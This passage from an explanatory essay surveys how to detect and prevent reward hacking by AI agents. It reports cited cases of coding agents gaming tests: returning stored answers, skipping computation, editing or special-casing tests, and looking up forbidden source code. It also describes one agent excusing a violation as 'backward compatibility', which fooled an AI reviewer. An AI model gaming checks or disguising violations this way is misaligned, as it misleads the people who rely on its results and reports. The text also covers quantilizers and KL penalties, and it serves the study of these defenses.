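The formula takes the larger of the two times because the chip can calculate and move data simultaneously. *CUDABench* (2026), which also scores programs against the hardware limit, gives the peak rates of one processor, the NVIDIA A40, as 37.4 trillion calculations and 696 GB per second. Suppose a task needs to perform 374 billion calculations and move 13.92 GB. The calculations take at least 10 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 20, so no program can finish in under 20. If the PyTorch version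 takes 60 milliseconds, a legitimate speed-up can be at most threefold, which rules out a fivefold one.

No agent can break a physical limit, so a measured time below that limit means that the program skipped some of the work, the clock was wrong, or somebody miscalculated the limit. Lin and colleagues therefore treat such a time as a reason to review both the program and their own calculation. Their calculation uses only the size of the data, so it can be wrong when the contents let a program legitimately skip some of the work, such as processing a long block of zeros.

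Running faster than the hardware limit is good evidence that a program cheats, but few cheating programs are that fast. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on three GPT models on 59 KernelBench tasks and flagged any program that ran more than 10% faster than the limit. This check flagged few programs, and a language model that read the code found far more cheating. For one GPT-5.2 agent, the average speed-up over PyTorch was 2.85 times with the cheating programs removed, but 5.34 times if those flagged by the language model were kept.

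A large speed-up over PyTorch may not bring a program near the limit. Across the tasks in SOL-ExecBench, speed-up had almost no correlation (0.10) with how close a program came to the limit, and a program could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time. The benchmark's PyTorch versions are meant to be readable rather than fast, so a large speed-up over them is weak evidence of cheating.

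### Finding where the gain came from

Most excess returns fall below any known ceiling, so an investigator has to look at how the agent achieved them. The excess return is the sum of the advantages of single actions, so the investigator can examine the steps where the agent gained. If the agent gains 18 seconds on the courier on every kilometre, the investigator should check its speed, and if it gains six minutes at a single junction, whether the road it took is open to traffic.

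Hari and colleagues gave their code reader the original program and a description of the work the task required, so it could look for missing steps. It found programs that returned a stored answer, left out part of the calculation, or processed some of the data and filled in the rest with zeros. Once an agent found such a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it, so the attempt where the speed first jumped is a good place to start reading.

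ImpossibleBench gives a rare measurement of how well this kind of reading works, because every pass is known to be a violation. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to review the records, the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the agent justified the forbidden behaviour as "backward compatibility", meaning that old settings would still work. A reviewer should therefore check what the program does before considering the agent's reasons.

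It can be unclear whether a gain is legitimate even when its source is known. The most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, calculating with less precise numbers than the task specified, accounted for 259 of the 589 rejected submissions. But some tasks don't need the full precision, and Lin and colleagues allow the technique when the answer stays within a tight tolerance.

### Scoring the run on a second measure

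An agent may raise a score in a way that harms something the score doesn't measure. A second measure that the agent wasn't trained on and can't see while working may reveal the harm.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that adding stronger tests to SWE-bench lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 74.4% to 58.0%, and GPT-5.2's, in its high-reasoning setting, from 71.8% to 56.8%. Some of the original passes were therefore undeserved, but a failed test doesn't show whether a programmer overlooked an unusual input or wrote code only for the tests they could see.

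A second measure can also reveal a drawback that some users would accept. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which adds hidden tests and measures memory use, finds that 28% of the best model's programs increased peak memory. Using more memory to save time is an ordinary engineering choice, but it would be a violation if the client's other programs needed that memory. The paper also warns that agents could learn to satisfy hidden tests if they are repeatedly told which ones they fail, so a second measure stays useful only if the agent doesn't learn from it.

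### Closing the suspected shortcut

If an agent owes its return to a shortcut, the return should fall when somebody closes the shortcut. Zhong and colleagues tested this by hiding the tests from the models. Cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary, solvable tasks, because honest programmers use tests to find mistakes. A lower score after closing a shortcut can therefore mean the agent has lost a legitimate tool.

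A narrower restriction let the models read the tests but not change them, and their performance on ordinary tasks recovered. This stopped most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it didn't stop models from writing special cases for the tests they could read. The experimenter has to guess which shortcut to close, and if the return doesn't fall afterwards, that shows only that the agent didn't need that particular shortcut.

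Researchers can also make a shortcut available and check whether models take it. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. In one experiment, the researchers gave models internet access but still told them not to cheat. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the models had looked up the original source code.

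### Judging the conduct without the score

Knowing the outcome can change a verdict. A steward who knows that a car won by a minute may look harder for a foul, or may be too impressed to see one. Zhong and colleagues used this effect deliberately. When they had Claude Opus 4 sort the cheating into types, they told it that every record was a successful cheating attempt, so that it would be less likely to call one legitimate. This was reasonable because they already knew that the records showed cheating, but it would ruin an investigation meant to find out whether cheating had occurred.

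Hiding the score also makes the evidence easier to combine. In the first Bayesian example, the odds of a violation start at 1 to 9. Violators are four times as likely as compliant agents to beat the courier, so an excess return raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Suppose that judges who see only the driving find fault with 50% of violators and 5% of compliant agents, whatever their times. If they find fault, the odds rise tenfold to 40 to 9, a probability of 82%. If the judges had seen the time and let it influence them, this calculation would count the time twice.

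### Teachers in Chicago

A study of cheating in Chicago's schools used several of these checks together. Each spring, about 100,000 pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The results helped decide which pupils had to attend summer school and which schools went on probation, so teachers had a reason to change answers or give them away. A class's scores could jump because the teacher cheated or because the teacher was excellent.

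Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, therefore combined changes in scores with patterns in the pupils' answers. They looked for a large gain followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, when the effect of cheating should disappear. They also used four signs that somebody had altered the answers:

- an improbable block of identical answers from several pupils
- answers that agreed unusually often across the whole class
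- strong agreement on a few questions but not on the rest
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

In 2002, the head of the school system invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest. The following year's scores didn't exist yet, so they had to rely on the gains so far and the answer patterns. Three to four weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff gave a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms, not all of which were retested in both subjects. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

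| Classrooms | Number | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| No large gain, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – | – |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
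| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | – | – |

In maths, the classes with suspicious answers had gained 30.0 points and the classes with ordinary answers 28.8, so the gains alone were not enough to tell them apart. On the retest, the first group lost more than three times as much as the second.

The control groups rule out two other explanations. Pupils knew the retest didn't count, so they might have tried less hard, but the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points. Unusually high scores also tend to fall on a second attempt, but the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept most of their gains.

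Checking only the classes with large score gains would have missed those in the second row. These classes had gained little more than average, but their retest scores suggest that the real gain in reading was only 7.8 points, about half a year's progress. Jacob and Levitt describe their teachers as bad teachers who had cheated to hide it.

Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a fall in scores on the retest. This pattern predicted a fall of about 10 points for classes in the most extreme 1%. Identical blocks of answers predicted a fall of only about 3 points, although they look more incriminating.

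Jacob and Levitt chose classes partly by their gains. In maths, the most suspicious group kept a gain of 19.3 points after the retest, above the city average of 16.9. They think this is because their selection favoured classes with large real gains, so any innocent classes it wrongly included were likely to be good ones. Judging the answers without looking at the gains would have avoided this bias.

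The school system further investigated the 29 classrooms where scores fell most sharply on the retest, including by looking for erased answers. The drop in scores couldn't show who had cheated, and in at least two schools the evidence pointed to administrators.

The retest prevented tampering, but not every way of raising a score without improving the pupils' skills. Jacob and Levitt cite earlier research in which much of the gain from high-stakes testing didn't carry over to other tests of the same skills. A class drilled on the style of the Iowa test would have kept its gain on the retest, which was another version of the same exam. The school system would have needed a different exam to find out whether those pupils had become better readers.

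## Should an agent be held close to expert behaviour?

Checks on a suspicious run begin only after the agent has earned its excess return. To prevent violations, a designer could cap the return so that the agent gains nothing by beating the expert, or keep the agent's behaviour close to the expert's. The designer could also learn the hidden constraints from demonstrations and then let the agent optimise freely within them.

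### Capping the return

The courier who drives the 20 km road at the limit takes 24 minutes, so a designer could try giving the agent less credit for each second it saves beyond that. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this isn't enough, because an agent that gains a little from going faster will still go faster. Its alternative is a utility that falls once the return passes a satisfactory level ω:

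u = −|ω − Σₜ γᵗ rₜ|

With ω at −1,440 and no discounting, a 24-minute trip has a utility of 0. An 18-minute trip and a 30-minute trip each have a utility of −360.

An agent can still reach the target by breaking a rule. It could drive at 66.7 km/h and then wait outside the customer's door for six minutes. If the traffic lights are unpredictable, it has a reason to do this, because time gained early can make up for a red light later. Its return would match the courier's exactly, so the cap would also have removed the higher return that could have alerted an observer to the violation.

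*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) replaces the single reward with a target range over several measures. The designer might ask for an average trip of 23 to 25 minutes and a range of fuel use. The algorithm plans a policy whose expected totals fall in that range, and uses safety criteria to choose among the possibilities. This is more flexible than a cap, but the designer still has to think of the right measures and criteria. The range also limits only the average, so equal numbers of 18-minute and 30-minute trips would meet the trip-time target.

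Both methods give up lawful improvements. An agent with a target of 24 minutes has no use for the 14 km road.

### Choosing among things the expert might do

The quantilizer is a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

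A q-quantilizer ranks the actions an expert might take by their reward and keeps the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often the expert takes it. It then picks at random from those actions, in the same proportions as the expert. At q = 1 it imitates the expert, and as q approaches 0 it always picks the highest-reward action the expert ever takes.

An "action" here can be a whole trip. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 trips by its couriers. On 998 of them, the courier drove the 20 km road lawfully in about 24 minutes. On one, the courier sped and took 18 minutes, and on the other, the courier happened to take the 14 km road and arrived lawfully in 16.8 minutes. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the fastest 100 trips, so it speeds 1% of the time.

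To derive the general bound, let D(a) be the probability that the expert takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under the expert, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. The other actions get a probability of 0. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm the action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

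Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expert's. If h is 1 for an action that breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise, expected harm is the rate of violation. If q is 0.1 and the expert breaks a constraint 0.1% of the time, the quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time. The couriers' case reaches this limit because the speeding trip is among the fastest 100. If the one violation had been a slow trip that ended with the van parked on the pavement, the quantilizer would never have copied it.

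The bound holds for every h at once, so we can apply it without knowing what the harm is. It also doesn't require the expert to be optimal, the hardest premise to check in the original argument.

### Where the bound is weak

Real experts also do good that the reward leaves out. Suppose some couriers spend two minutes carrying parcels upstairs for customers who can't. These trips are slow, so a quantilizer drops them. If the couriers' hidden benefits and hidden harms cancel out on average, the quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out the effect. Let U be the stated reward. If the hidden part of the reward averages at least −k under the experts and never exceeds c, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

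E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

At q = 0.1, this subtracts ten times k and nine times c. If the hidden good has no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, using human demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and cover ground. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than ordinary agents in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied. This may be partly because the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers.

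Quantilizing a long task one step at a time can also defeat the purpose. Suppose couriers drive 20 km trips and have an independent 1 in 10 chance of speeding on each kilometre. The chance that they speed the whole way is then 1 in 10²⁰. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses whole trips can raise this to at most 1 in 10¹⁹, but one that chooses each kilometre separately always takes the fastest tenth, so it speeds the whole way. The expected distance driven too fast rises only tenfold, from 2 km to 20 km, as the bound allows. But if the tyres fail only after 20 km of speeding, an accident that was nearly impossible becomes certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for quantilizing a sequential task properly, and shows that this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

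The main drawback is lost performance. The 0.1-quantilizer in the couriers' example saves an average of about eight seconds a trip, while the 14 km road would save more than seven minutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect quantilizers to improve safety enough to justify this kind of loss, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where nothing could go wrong.

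### A penalty for drifting away

Developers of chatbots commonly use a softer limit. They start from a reference policy π₀, such as a model trained to imitate people, and penalise the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

E[R] − w · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where w is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Scobee and Sastry used to decide when to stop adding constraints. Here it is the average, over the agent's own actions, of log(π(a)/π₀(a)). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

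R(a) − w( log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1 ) + m = 0

The constant m makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(R(a)/w)

The agent takes the reference policy's probability for each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

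The table applies the formula to the 1,000 courier trips, with a reward of −1 per minute.

| Penalty strength w | Ordinary trips | Speeding trip | 14 km road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 36.4% | 14.7% | 48.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 8.3% | 91.6% |

A quantilizer limits the agent to a fixed multiple of how often the expert takes an action, but the penalty sets no such limit. At w = 1 the agent speeds 147 times as often as the couriers did, because the time saved outweighs the penalty. It speeds less often at w = 0.5 only because the lawful short road happens to be faster still. If one courier had sped along the short road and arrived in 12.6 minutes, an agent under a weak penalty would have favoured that trip above all the others.

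When the reward is faulty, a moderate penalty can be better than either extreme. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, two of which are rare and poor but score highest on the faulty reward. As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a more general result, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law". A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy conveys an enormous amount of information about the true reward, but a suitably restrained agent can improve on present performance. The designer has to find the right amount of restraint without seeing the true reward.

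### Where the agent ends up

Small differences from an expert's behaviour can add up. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every dose than a doctor would stays close to the doctor's actions, but may leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalises differences in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action.

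They assume that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward as long as the agent follows a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, but the correlation disappears when a car stops on the slip road to keep the highway clear. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

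Each gain is measured against the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, χ², grows with the ratio of their probabilities, whereas KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² penalizes visits to very unusual states much more heavily. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the agent may have done worse than the base policy.

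They tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and on a small game in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn credit by standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The table gives the true reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
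| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Penalising only departures from the base policy's actions prevented the disasters but did not improve on the base policy in the epidemic and insulin tasks. With the occupancy penalty, the insulin agent achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. The epidemic agent achieved only 11%, so staying close to the base policy still meant losing most of the possible improvement there.

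These results show each method at its best, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The paper's theory includes a formula for the strength, but using it requires r, the correlation with the unknown reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, so a wrong guess would do less harm.

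A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), drops the penalty and instead trains the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable of all rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The protection still depends on the true reward having that correlation.

### An imitator is not the expert

All these methods require the designer to know how the expert behaves, but the designer usually has only a model trained to imitate the expert. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent kept close to the model may not stay close to the expert.

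Suppose a courier would never drive on the pavement, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns this a probability of 1 in 200. An agent that matches the imitator exactly, driving on the pavement once in 200 trips, has zero divergence from it. The courier's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005. But the agent's divergence from the courier is infinite, because the agent does something the courier never does. A quantilizer has the same problem. With q at 0.1, it could drive on the pavement on 5% of its trips, because its bound is ten times the imitator's rate, not ten times the courier's rate of zero.

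Cohen and colleagues prove that more data does very little to solve this for an idealised imitator that assigns some probability to every pattern a computer could follow and that fits the recordings. One such pattern is that people behave as recorded until something unprecedented happens, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. This pattern fits the recordings perfectly, so the imitator must give it some probability, and more if it is simple to describe. The agent can wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to this pattern. It incurs one penalty for switching and almost none afterwards. The size of that penalty depends on how complicated the pattern is, not on how much data the imitator has been given.

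They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a program rewarded it according to how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. Over the whole conversation, the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats, the units of KL with natural logarithms. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. With 10 nats, this happened some of the time. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

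Ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference policy would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations Mixtral learned from had such a silent teacher, though they didn't check. The limit was also loose compared with that of a 0.1-quantilizer choosing whole conversations, which could never diverge by more than 2.3 nats in total. It looks tight only when spread over 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes, because that makes it 0.04 nats per token. The experiment is therefore better evidence against judging closeness token by token than against tight limits in general, and Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total. They also acknowledge that the result doesn't directly confirm their theorem, because today's models are too weak to behave as it describes.

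Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps several plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one model gives driving on the pavement a probability of 1% and another gives it 0, the imitator uses 0. As long as one of the models is correct, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the real expert. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall becomes the probability that the agent asks a person for help. They cite a proof that these requests become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman agent achieves.

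### Diplomacy with people

In the board game Diplomacy, staying close to human behaviour helped an agent win. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, and they usually have to cooperate to do well. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, learned by playing against itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game it did badly with anyone other than copies of itself, probably because it had never learned how people cooperate.

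Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents called Diplodocus with a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play. They then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with 14% for an equal share and 13% for another agent, DORA. Both versions outscored every person who played more than two games. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

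The margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The penalty was also not the only difference between DORA and Diplodocus. A closer comparison comes from games against other programs, which included a version of DORA that started from human play but then trained without a penalty. It scored 15%, while the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%. Starting from human play was not enough, because the agent drifted away from it.

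However, the penalty on Diplodocus's own moves was light. When it planned, it assumed that players varied in how closely they kept to human habits, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with the weakest penalty in that range. Much of the benefit probably came from predicting people correctly. GT Sophy's designers learned the importance of such predictions when their agent ran into human drivers who braked early. This evidence supports teaching an agent what people expect more strongly than it supports forbidding the agent to do anything people wouldn't.

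### The shorter road again

Learning the constraints and then optimising freely is the only one of the three approaches that could let an agent take the 14 km road on every trip. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained training just moves the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. Inferring the constraints from demonstrations avoids some of that work, but if the program misses one, nothing else stops the agent from violating it. The program may also wrongly rule out the short road, as several of the earlier methods would. If the learned constraint is a map, a person can at least find and correct the mistake.

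Holding an agent close to the expert's behaviour does not separate speeding from lawful use of the short road. A quantilizer treats the two trips in the company's records alike, since each happened once in 1,000 trips and each was fast. Setting q at 0.5 limits speeding and use of the short road to 0.2% of trips each. At q = 0.001 the agent would take the short road every time, but the bound would then allow a violation on every trip, and the agent would obey the law only because the fastest recorded trip happened to be lawful. Even an agent that purely imitated the expert would speed once in 1,000 trips. A designer who wanted no speeding at all would have to exclude everything that rare, including the short road, unless somebody checked that it was open to traffic and told the agent so.
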